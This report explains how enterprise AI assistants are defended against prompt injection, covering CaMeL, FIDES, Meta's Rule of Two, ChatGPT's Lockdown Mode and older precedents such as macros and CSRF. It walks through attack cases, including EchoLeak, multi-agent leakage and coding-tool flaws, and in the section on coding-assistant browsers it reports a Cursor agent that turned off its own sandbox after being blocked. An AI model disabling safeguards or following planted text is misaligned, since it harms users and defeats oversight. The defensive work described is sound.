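Software can also keep credentials away from the agent. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that blocks access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent program's memory. The operating system's kernel enforces these limits, so the model can't override them. The tool is for agents on a developer's own machine, not for long-running agents on a server. OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed, can run its tools in isolated containers, but users have to switch this on, and its documentation warns that the boundary isn't perfect.

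### Separate sessions for outside text

Another approach is to let a model read outside text only where it can do little harm. Suppose the buyer wants to know which suppliers have reported a late delivery. Software can start a separate model for each message, with no tools and no other data, and ask it for a yes or no. The software then collects the answers and gives the buyer's assistant a list of late suppliers. Planted text in one message can make that message's answer wrong, but can't affect the other answers or reach the assistant.

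Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern, after a standard method for splitting up large computations. It works because a yes-or-no answer has no room for instructions. If the buyer also wants to know why each delivery is late, the separate models have to return sentences, and those sentences can carry planted text into the next session. The pattern also requires that the sessions share no memory.

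Using separate models slows the assistant down. Tallam and Miller (2025) estimate in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that reading ten emails this way can take more than ten seconds, based on one to two seconds per request to GPT-4. Running the models at the same time would reduce the delay but wouldn't lower the cost.

### Fewer exits, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

An app that displays answers as plain text, without loading images, blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out. The buyer no longer sees pictures in her answers, but she may hardly notice. Links still work if she clicks them, and link previews must be blocked separately.

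Fixed destinations reduce the assistant's usefulness more. If it can write only to colleagues, it can't ask late suppliers for a new date. The restriction stops it from mailing the rival's quote to an outsider, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted text could still make it email a colleague, asking them to approve a risky action or ignore an alert. The message would come from the buyer's own account. If the restriction is a list of trusted web domains, an attacker may also control one of them or have an account on it.

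OpenAI offers a ready-made version of this defence in ChatGPT, an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans. In June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

Lockdown Mode limits or turns off these features:

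- live web access, leaving only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored
- images in answers
- Deep Research, which carries out long web searches
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT takes actions for the user
- network access for code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space
- live connectors
- file downloads

These restrictions don't depend on the model detecting an attack. If ChatGPT follows planted instructions and tries to open an attacker's web page, the request never leaves OpenAI's network.

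Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Lockdown Mode "does not deterministically prevent prompt injections from reaching the context". For instance, a stored copy of a web page can contain planted instructions that could still make ChatGPT give the user a wrong account number. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* also says that the feature cannot prevent injections.

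Administrators of company accounts can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. This lets people who depend on a connected mailbox use the mode, but if an administrator allows an app to send mail, a successful injection could use it to send data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and aims it at people such as executives and security teams. But a buyer who handles competing suppliers' quotes and reads strangers' mail all day has at least as much reason to use it as most executives.

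In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features, such as network access in its coding agent Codex. The labels make users aware of the danger but don't remove any part of the attack path.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* lets developers choose which part of the path to remove. An unsupervised agent may have no more than two of three properties in a session: it reads untrustworthy text, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot:

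- **Without untrustworthy text**, Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- **Without private data**, it works somewhere that contains nothing sensitive, such as a test environment.
- **Without free communication**, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the company's files.

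Meta's diagram of the rule labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads text from outsiders and can change records could delete orders or alter a supplier's bank details, even if it can't read any private documents. Meta could reply that a payment system is a "sensitive system", so this agent has all three properties. That reading is fair, but it makes safety depend on how broadly the developer interprets "sensitive". A developer could easily have judged Cline's issue-sorting agent harmless because it handled public reports.

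An injection can also cause harm after communication is removed, for example by putting false payment details in the buyer's summary. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user approves an action without reading it. The rule is a useful first check, but a company shouldn't treat passing it as proof that a design is safe.

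### Deciding the steps before reading the mail

The Rule of Two treats the agent as a single unit, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for its internal structure. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design rules out some tasks.

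| Design | How it limits planted text | What the agent loses | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Every task that isn't on the list | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Tasks whose steps depend on what a message says | Change the content of a planned email |
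| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Details that the restricted answer can't hold | Falsify the answer about its own item |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Tasks in which the planning model must read the text | Change the text or address that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Steps that the program didn't foresee | Change the values that the program handles |
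| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the request's exact wording | Act through anything that remains in the context |

The action selector suits a shop's chatbot that only needs to find an order or point to a settings page. Context minimisation also protects against manipulation by the user. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount, the software deletes the customer's words before the model writes the quote.

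For a mail assistant, the paper considers plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual design. Under plan-then-execute, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it opens the calendar. Text planted in an invitation can't add a step or a recipient, but it can change the contents of the email.

The paper finds that this makes a mail assistant only slightly less useful, because the user's request normally determines the steps. That seems right for sending a schedule but not for the buyer's request to deal with her routine mail, because what she wants done depends on the messages.

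### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which combines a fixed program with two models and adds labels to the data. CaMeL builds on the two-model design that Willison proposed in April 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison accepts the paper's criticism that his design had a security flaw. The planning model was safe from planted text, but the reading model could still return an attacker's email address, and the agent would then send a document to it.

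Suppose the buyer asks CaMeL to find the new delivery contact in a supplier's last email and send that person the order schedule. CaMeL processes the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
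3. The reading model extracts the contact's address from the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source, the supplier's email, and labels the schedule with the people who may read it.
5. Before the program sends anything, a policy checks the labels. If the address isn't one the company trusts, the software blocks the message or asks the buyer.

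The program would look roughly like this:

```
mail     = last_email(sender="supplier")
contact  = ask_reader("Find the delivery contact", mail, type=EmailAddress)
schedule = open_file("Order schedule")
send_email(to=contact, attachment=schedule)
```

Planted text in the email can change the value of `contact`, but it can't add a fifth line.

The labels follow the data through every step. If the program builds a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, anyone who could have influenced either may have influenced *z*, and only people who may read both may read *z*:

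sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A confidentiality policy then lets the program send *z* to a group of recipients *R* only if R ⊆ readers(z), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into *z*.

This rule protects the rival's quote. Only the buyer and the rival may read the quote, and only the buyer and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Text that draws on both may therefore be read only by the buyer, so the interpreter won't send it to the supplier. The interpreter doesn't have to recognise a price or a planted instruction, and disguising the data wouldn't help the attacker, because the label depends on where the text came from.

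The rule also blocks legitimate work. If only the purchasing team may read the order schedule, the program can't send it to the delivery contact until someone adds the supplier as a reader.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. Tallam and Miller criticise this because attackers can trick employees into submitting a harmful request. The links in Reprompt and SearchLeak filled in the user's request automatically, so CaMeL would have made its plan from the attacker's words.

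Data can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a program repeats a harmless web request once for each unpaid invoice, the website's owner can count the requests to learn how many invoices are unpaid. Errors and response times can also leak information. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting repeated requests or combining them into one.

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still has trouble thinking through such policies. He also worries that users who receive many approval requests will start approving everything, as happened in Anthropic's later study of coding agents.

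Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose sorting actions by risk to reduce the number of approval requests. They cite NIST's zero trust guidance as a model because it adjusts access according to the operation's sensitivity and the circumstances. The assistant could read low-risk data after a basic check, would ask for confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and would need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the organisation. In a purchasing department, though, every message to a supplier is visible outside, so the buyer would still have to answer most of the requests.

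### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports its own run, in which CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%) and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues found that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed between 70% and 99% of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four groups.

These tests used different set-ups, so the difference between their figures doesn't show how much the defence reduces task performance. *SecureClaw* presents a competing defence, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and it tested CaMeL using an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. Either fact could have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

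Part of the disagreement may come from the policy checks, which testers can switch off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. CaMeL blocked every attack with the checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. Some attacks succeeded with the checks off, because a fixed program doesn't protect the values inside it. A high completion rate and a perfect security record may therefore come from different settings, so a company should ask for both results from the same setting.

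Two attacks succeeded even against the fixed program when the checks were off. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified, so the file's author could choose the tool. No design can easily separate an attack from a legitimate instruction when the user has asked the agent to obey the file.

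### FIDES: deciding one step at a time

Costa and colleagues' own defence, FIDES, uses the same kind of labels as CaMeL but lets the planning model choose one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the text.

The paper illustrates the method with requests to a mail assistant. If the user wants her latest emails forwarded, the planning model only has to pass on the sealed text. If she wants a summary, a second model, which reads the emails but has no tools, writes the summary into another variable, and the planning model passes that on. Text planted in an email can spoil the summary but can't change where it is sent.

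The hardest request is to add a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting, because the next step depends on what the emails say. FIDES lets the reading model answer yes or no, and shows the planning model only that answer. The answer is one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore allow the calendar event even though the answer came from untrusted text.

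Several small answers can together carry a longer message, however, just as the links an agent chooses can spell out a name. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry any of about a million messages, so a company that allows such answers should also limit how many can influence one task.

Costa and colleagues tested how much such limits hinder agents that use GPT-4o. The table gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

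| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Once the ordinary agent with checks has read an untrusted message, it can no longer take consequential actions. This restriction is close to the rule David C cites in his NCSC article, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads. In the table, the restriction halved the number of office tasks the agent could complete, which gives an idea of how much that rule would limit an agent. FIDES recovered more than half of the loss by keeping untrusted text sealed.

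With the checks on, none of the attacks achieved a result that the policies prohibited, but 21 succeeded against FIDES when the checks were off, about as many as against the much simpler tool filter. The guarantee against prohibited results therefore comes from the checks, while the sealed variables keep the agent useful.

Travel tasks show that a more elaborate defence can also make an agent perform worse. The policies already allowed many of the travel tools after the agent had read untrusted text, so they did not lower the ordinary agent's score, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

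An agent can complete a task while using poor judgement. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious payment. FIDES had hidden the payments' descriptions from the model, so the model guessed from the size of a payment and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

### The buyer's assistant under each design

The choice of defence determines which of the buyer's requests her assistant can still handle. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that suppliers count as outsiders.

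| Request | Reads colleagues' mail only | Needs approval to send or change anything | Fixed plan with labels | Cannot send or connect outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this week's supplier mail | Lost | Works | Works | Works |
| Compare a new price with last year's contract | Works only if she types in the price | Works | Works | Works |
| Ask late suppliers for a new date | Works from order records | One approval per message | Works if the labels let suppliers see their own orders | Lost |
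| Add a meeting if a supplier asks for one | Lost | One approval per meeting | Works if a policy allows it | Works if the calendar stays inside the company |
| Deal with routine supplier mail | Lost | A long series of approvals | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

No arrangement preserves the last request as she wants it, because the assistant would have to act on outsiders' wishes without supervision. But a company can divide the request into smaller ones. For example, an assistant with a fixed plan could confirm delivery dates that match existing orders and leave everything else to the buyer.

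The summary and the price comparison work in most columns, but an outsider could still distort them. Whichever design her company chooses, the buyer should check the original quotes before placing a large order.

### Successors in 2026

Researchers have extended CaMeL to longer plans, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and groups of agents. These extensions are research prototypes, and their results come from benchmarks and staged attacks.

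Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs. CaMeL's own policies check each action as it comes up, so a long task may fail at the last step, after the company has paid for all the others. CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses a model checker, a program that searches such maps for rule violations. For the buyer's company, a rule might be:

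Always(change bank details ⇒ second person has approved)

If any path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model can add the missing approval. The method is conservative about repeated steps, so it may reject some safe programs. It also can't check facts that appear only during the task, such as the actual recipient of a message, so CaMeL's checks cover those.

Some agents operate a computer through its screen instead of calling tools. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write the whole program, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared or a click failed, without seeing the screen. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted text couldn't add steps, but a fake button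 could still mislead the model that read the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. CaMeL's policies don't help much here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

Groups of agents create a more basic problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to search a database and another to send messages. Each agent had CaMeL's protection, though without its optional data policies. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator both treated text planted in the database as data. The coordinator then put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

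The repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the data keeps its labels. In a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair may still be worth the extra work, because the 0.2% figure covers only the benchmark's attacks, and the Slack example shows what an attacker can do by targeting the boundary between agents. The repair reduced the number of tasks the system could complete, though by less with stronger models.

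Two agents can each keep outside text separate from instructions and still lose that separation when one calls the other. A company that buys its agents from several vendors should therefore ask how the agents pass data to each other.

### What monitoring can catch afterwards

Monitoring can reveal an attack that succeeded, or one that failed and may be tried again. A blocked action is one of the most useful signals. If a policy stops the assistant from sending a supplier text based on a rival's quote, the labels can help an investigator find the message that influenced the attempt. A filter alert usually identifies only a suspicious passage, without evidence that the assistant acted on it.

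Policies also block legitimate work. With no attacker present, switching on FIDES's checks reduced the share of office tasks completed by 4.5 percentage points. If the same share of 1,000 daily requests failed, the security team would have 45 false alarms to review each day. Grouping them by the source of the untrusted text would help, because one outside email that causes refusals in ten mailboxes deserves attention before ten unrelated refusals.

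The company needs records of what the assistant read and did, as well as what it answered. OpenAI offers ChatGPT's business customers a log of which apps employees used, what data they shared and which sources they connected. With such a log, the company can see that the assistant opened the rival's quote just after reading a supplier's email. The log may not record data leaving through the vendor's own servers, as in ReLeak, so the company may have to ask the vendor for records of those transfers.

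Monitoring can't bring back data that has left, so the speed of the response matters. Once an investigator finds planted text, the company can take these steps:

1. Disconnect the affected assistant and revoke any tokens it could have exposed.
2. Save a copy of the planted text, then search other mailboxes and shared files for it.
3. Delete the text from every place where the assistant could read it again, including saved memory and stored copies of documents.
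4. List what the assistant opened, sent and changed after it first read the text.
5. Check changed records against a source that the assistant couldn't edit.

Taking the assistant offline also prevents the buyer and her colleagues from using it for any of their work. A company that can switch off a single connector or tool can act sooner, because a false alarm then does less damage. If the planted text concerned payments, somebody should also phone the supplier, on a number the company had before the attack, before it pays the next invoice.

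## How the risk compares with earlier enterprise software

Earlier enterprise software also followed instructions from outsiders. Office programs ran code that strangers had put in documents, and browsers sent requests that their users never intended. Most of these problems have become less serious, though some took decades. Several of the remedies could also help with AI assistants.

### Five earlier cases

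A macro is a small program inside a Word or Excel document, usually written to automate a repetitive task. It runs with the access of whoever opens the document. Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in 1995, and in March 1999 Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 entries in each victim's address book. For years the main protection was a warning that let users choose whether to enable the macro, so attackers put instructions in their documents to click yes.

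In 2016, Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but each company had to switch it on. Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block these macros by default, paused the change in July after complaints, and resumed it later that month. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Part of that fall came before the block had reached most customers, presumably because attackers had read the announcement. Many switched to other file types.

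Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. Parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input out of the database command, already existed, but many programmers didn't use them. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection in the file transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), which Peter Watkins named in 2001, the confused deputy is the browser. When the buyer signs in to her bank, the bank gives her browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to the bank. Browsers used to do this even when a page on another site started the request. A malicious page could therefore make her browser send the bank a transfer order with a valid cookie.

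Websites now put a secret random value, called a token, in each of their forms and refuse requests that lack it. The malicious page can't read the token because the same-origin policy, a browser rule, keeps one site's pages from reading another's. Web frameworks began adding tokens automatically, and in 2020 Chrome stopped attaching cookies to most requests that start on another site, unless the receiving website had opted out.

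Cloud applications linked by OAuth gave attackers another way to get access. In May 2017, an app calling itself Google Docs asked people for access to their Gmail accounts, then emailed the same invitation to their contacts. It didn't need their passwords because they approved the access. Google shut it down within about an hour. From November 2020, Microsoft stopped its customers' employees from approving most new apps from publishers it hadn't verified. A company can also require an administrator's approval.

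Enterprise search is the closest precedent for what an assistant exposes to employees. Google began selling a search appliance for company files in 2002, and Microsoft's Delve, released in 2014, suggested colleagues' documents to people who hadn't searched for anything. These products followed the permissions on each file, so they too could show employees files that had been shared too widely.

| Case | Who could supply the input | Whose authority it used | What separated instructions from data | What reduced the harm |
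|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | Anyone who could send a document | The person who opened it | The file format marked macros as code, but a click let them run | A default block on macros from the internet |
| SQL injection | Any visitor to the website | The website's database account | Nothing, if the program pasted input into a command | Parameterised queries |
| CSRF | Anyone whose page the user opened | The user's signed-in session | Nothing showed the site which page had started a request | Tokens in forms, then stricter cookie defaults |
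| OAuth applications | Anyone who could register an app | The user's, through a token | The app was a separate program, and a consent screen was the only check | Verified publishers, administrator approval and revoking tokens |
| Enterprise search | Anyone who could save a file in the index | The person searching | The search engine displayed text and never acted on it | Correct permissions |
| AI assistants | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | The user's, or a standing credential's | Markers and training, which the model can go against | So far, narrower access, fewer exits and checks on actions |

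Macros, CSRF and OAuth apps became less dangerous when a few large vendors changed a default, which protected even people who had never heard of the problem. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is still optional, so it resembles the optional macro-blocking setting Microsoft introduced in 2016 more than the default block of 2022.

### What existing controls cover

Breach statistics support the view that assistants mostly add to familiar problems. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches. This route overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. Third parties such as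 suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from a year earlier, when the share must have been about 30%.

The theft of Drift's tokens fits this pattern. A company that already lists its suppliers, limits what their tokens can access and revokes unneeded tokens would do the same for an AI supplier. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera.pages.dev, 2026), a personal blog post, notes that none of Verizon's main themes is a new category. Verizon concluded that "the fundamentals still matter most", as quoted in Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*.

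Patching is one of those fundamentals. Security Point Break reports that organisations patched more in 2025 but still fell behind attackers. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that remediation rates worsened. Both can be true if the number of flaws grew faster than the number of repairs. For an assistant like Copilot, the delay depends mostly on the vendor, because Microsoft repairs it on its own servers. Coding assistants on employees' laptops and MCP servers that a company runs itself need updates like other software, and those updates may take just as long.

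In IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches (IBM, 2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). An experienced security team would recognise either problem without knowing how a language model works.

Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that 92% of the affected organisations lacked controls such as role-based access and multi-factor authentication on their AI systems. Among all the organisations in the study, about 60% did not apply access controls to their AI models and data. The gap suggests that missing controls raised the risk, but it could also arise because organisations look harder for missing controls after an incident.

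IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the 20% represents over 120 of the more than 600 organisations in the study. The share among all companies is probably much lower. The study's figure rose to 20% from about one in eight the year before.

Unapproved AI tools also have a precedent in the personal email and file-sharing accounts that employees have used for years. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. Such use is now the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detects, and its share has quadrupled in a year. Employees submitted source code more often than any other type of data. Existing tools that detect confidential files leaving a company can catch some of these submissions, but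 they will have more trouble with a paragraph that an employee has reworded.

Access controls and timely patching would not have prevented EchoLeak. The employee had permission to read everything that Copilot retrieved, and there was no patch to install until Microsoft wrote one.

### Where the old remedies fall short

The macro block works because software can tell with certainty whether a document contains a macro, and because most documents don't need one. Instructions in ordinary language can't be blocked the same way, because no program can reliably pick out the sentence in a supplier's email that the assistant shouldn't follow, and nearly every business email asks for something. A default that blocked all text from outsiders would be enforceable, but the buyer's assistant couldn't then summarise her suppliers' mail.

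Parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, don't transfer to the model because it has no separate channel for data, as David C explained in the NCSC's article. CaMeL comes closest, because ordinary software holds the data while a fixed program runs. But a programmer who writes a database query knows in advance what it should do, whereas a user often wants an assistant to work out the next step from what it reads.

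Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with older injection attacks on databases, script interpreters and operating systems. One difference they list is that the older attacks are deterministic. An input that breaks into a database will keep working until the flaw is repaired, so a tester can confirm the repair by trying the input again. An email carrying a prompt injection may fail ten times and work on the eleventh, so a tester who sees it fail can't be sure that the flaw has been fixed.

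They also argue that the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because SQL injection normally damages only the database, while prompt injection can use everything the application has access to. They are right about how far prompt injection can spread, but an attack that starts with a database can also do widespread damage. The MOVEit attackers started with SQL injection and went on to take files from thousands of organisations.

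An assistant also connects systems that used to be separate. Previously, the buyer might have had a stranger's email, the contract archive and the payment system open on her screen, but she was the only connection between them. OAuth applications already moved data between services, but their programmers decided in advance which data went where, and a reviewer could check the code. An assistant makes that decision each time, based on a context that may include the stranger's email.

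The CSRF token may be the most useful precedent, because it solved a problem of the same form. The bank could verify whose browser had sent a request but not whether she had meant to send it. In SC Media, Nik Kale proposes something similar for agents, which he calls a signed intent digest:

1. The user makes a request, and software outside the model records it together with the operation it calls for.
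2. The software turns this record into a short code, signs it and ties it to the session.
3. The code accompanies every tool call the agent makes.
4. The tool checks the signature and refuses the call if the operation doesn't match the one on record.

If the buyer asks for a summary and planted text makes the agent try to change a supplier's bank details, the tool will block the change, even though the agent's credentials are valid. For the most important operations, Kale would also have the agent only prepare the change. A second tool would check the state of the session, and perhaps require a person's approval, before making it.

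A CSRF token is simpler to get right, because the bank's form defines the request completely. With an agent, somebody has to translate "ask the late suppliers for a new date" into permitted operations. If the record only permits the agent to send mail, a message containing a rival's quote still complies with it. A more detailed record would have to name the recipients and the content, which may depend on mail the agent has not yet read. Kale cites a related research system, VIGIL, that cut attack success rates by more than 22% compared with the best defences of its type. That helps, but properly made CSRF tokens should let a website reject every forged request.

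### Browsers that read every tab

Some AI features also weaken protections that had been working well. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a suspicious page in one tab from reading what a bank's site displays in another. A browser's built-in AI agent weakens this separation because it has to read across sites to be useful. To compare offers from three suppliers' websites, for example, it needs the contents of all three.

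Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven such browsers and found that four created ways around the policy, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Some Agentic AI Browsers Come with Major Cybersecurity Risks*. They demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in which one website took information from another embedded in it. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, a senior author, said that browser agents aren't ready for the public.

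Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how the vendors responded. Perplexity and OpenAI objected that the researchers had not shown a complete attack. The researchers said Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged constructively. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The objection has some merit for Comet, where the researchers found the conditions for an attack but did not carry one out. It is less convincing from OpenAI, because the team moved data between sites in Atlas.

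*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem and finds that existing AI browsers often break the policy even when nobody is attacking. An agent that copies text from one site into a form on another may be doing what its user wants, but the browser would not let an ordinary script move data that way. The researchers also added their own enforcement to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and report that the agent remained useful and ran only slightly slower. If independent tests confirm this, vendors could restore much of the old protection without giving up the feature.

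CSRF tokens also offer less protection when an AI agent acts for the user. A forged request normally fails because the malicious page can't read the token, but an agent that follows planted instructions can open a bank's real form and submit it with a valid token, as the user would. The website can't distinguish this request from one the user intended, so it would need a fresh confirmation from the user to stop it.

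### Coding assistants and the features underneath them

Coding assistants have the same effect on older software on the developer's own computer. *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes more than 30 flaws that the researcher Ari Marzouk published in December 2025, 24 of which received CVE numbers. Every tool he tested was vulnerable. He thinks their makers had treated the editor's existing features as safe because they had been there for years. One such feature automatically downloads a reference file when a document mentions its address. That was convenient when only the developer wrote the documents, but an agent influenced by an outsider can write a document that makes the editor contact the outsider's server.

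Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a similar problem, GhostApproval, in six coding assistants. It involves symbolic links, a decades-old Unix feature that lets a file name point to a file elsewhere. A developer could approve an edit to a harmless-looking project file while the agent changed a sensitive file outside the project. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It did add a warning around the time of publication, and current versions of Claude Code show where the link leads. Windsurf worried Wiz most, because it changed the file before the approval buttons appeared.

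In October 2026, Forever Security published research on the small browsers now built into coding assistants to let the AI preview a project or read a web page. A normal browser enforces three rules: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. Vendors had loosened these rules to make the previews work. Forever tested five products and found one of the rules broken in each, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

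| Product | What a page or file could do | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program after one keypress | Patched it on 1 October without replying to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed it on 13 October, before Forever had reported it |
| Claude Desktop | Read the rest of the disk after one click | Declined Forever's report but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later |
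| VS Code | Read the rest of the disk after one click | Declined the report and had no fix as of 29 October |
| Codex | Read the rest of the disk after one click | Had not replied to a July report and had no fix as of 29 October |

The attack on the disk began with a project that looked like a dull financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, then clicked a link in the assistant's answer. On Forever's test machine, the file collected sign-in keys and sent them out without showing anything on screen. Cursor's flaw was harder to exploit reliably because the attack depended on the model. In one test, when the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and asked to try again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

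Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because their products ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an AI tool is unusable on a project the developer hasn't trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust". The vendors have a point, because a stranger's project can contain harmful code that runs when the developer builds it, with or without AI. But the history of macros supports Weizman's argument. Office also asked users whether they trusted a document, and attackers got past this for more than 20 years until Microsoft stopped relying on it. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, which also supports his argument.

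### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Most of the well-known findings about assistants are demonstrations. Researchers found EchoLeak, ReLeak and GhostApproval, the vendors repaired most of the affected products, and nobody has identified a victim. Of the confirmed attacks described so far that began with planted text, the largest is the one on Cline, which put unwanted software on about 4,000 developers' machines. The Drift thefts did more damage to companies, but the thieves used stolen tokens rather than planted text. So far, no known prompt injection attack has been on the scale of the MOVEit attack.

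Published counts can mix demonstrations with real attacks. Brodt and colleagues examine 36 studies and incidents and describe many of them (21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction) as attacks that passed through at least four stages, from first entry to final damage. The collection is good evidence of how complex attacks can become, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals carry them out because it combines researchers' work with real incidents.

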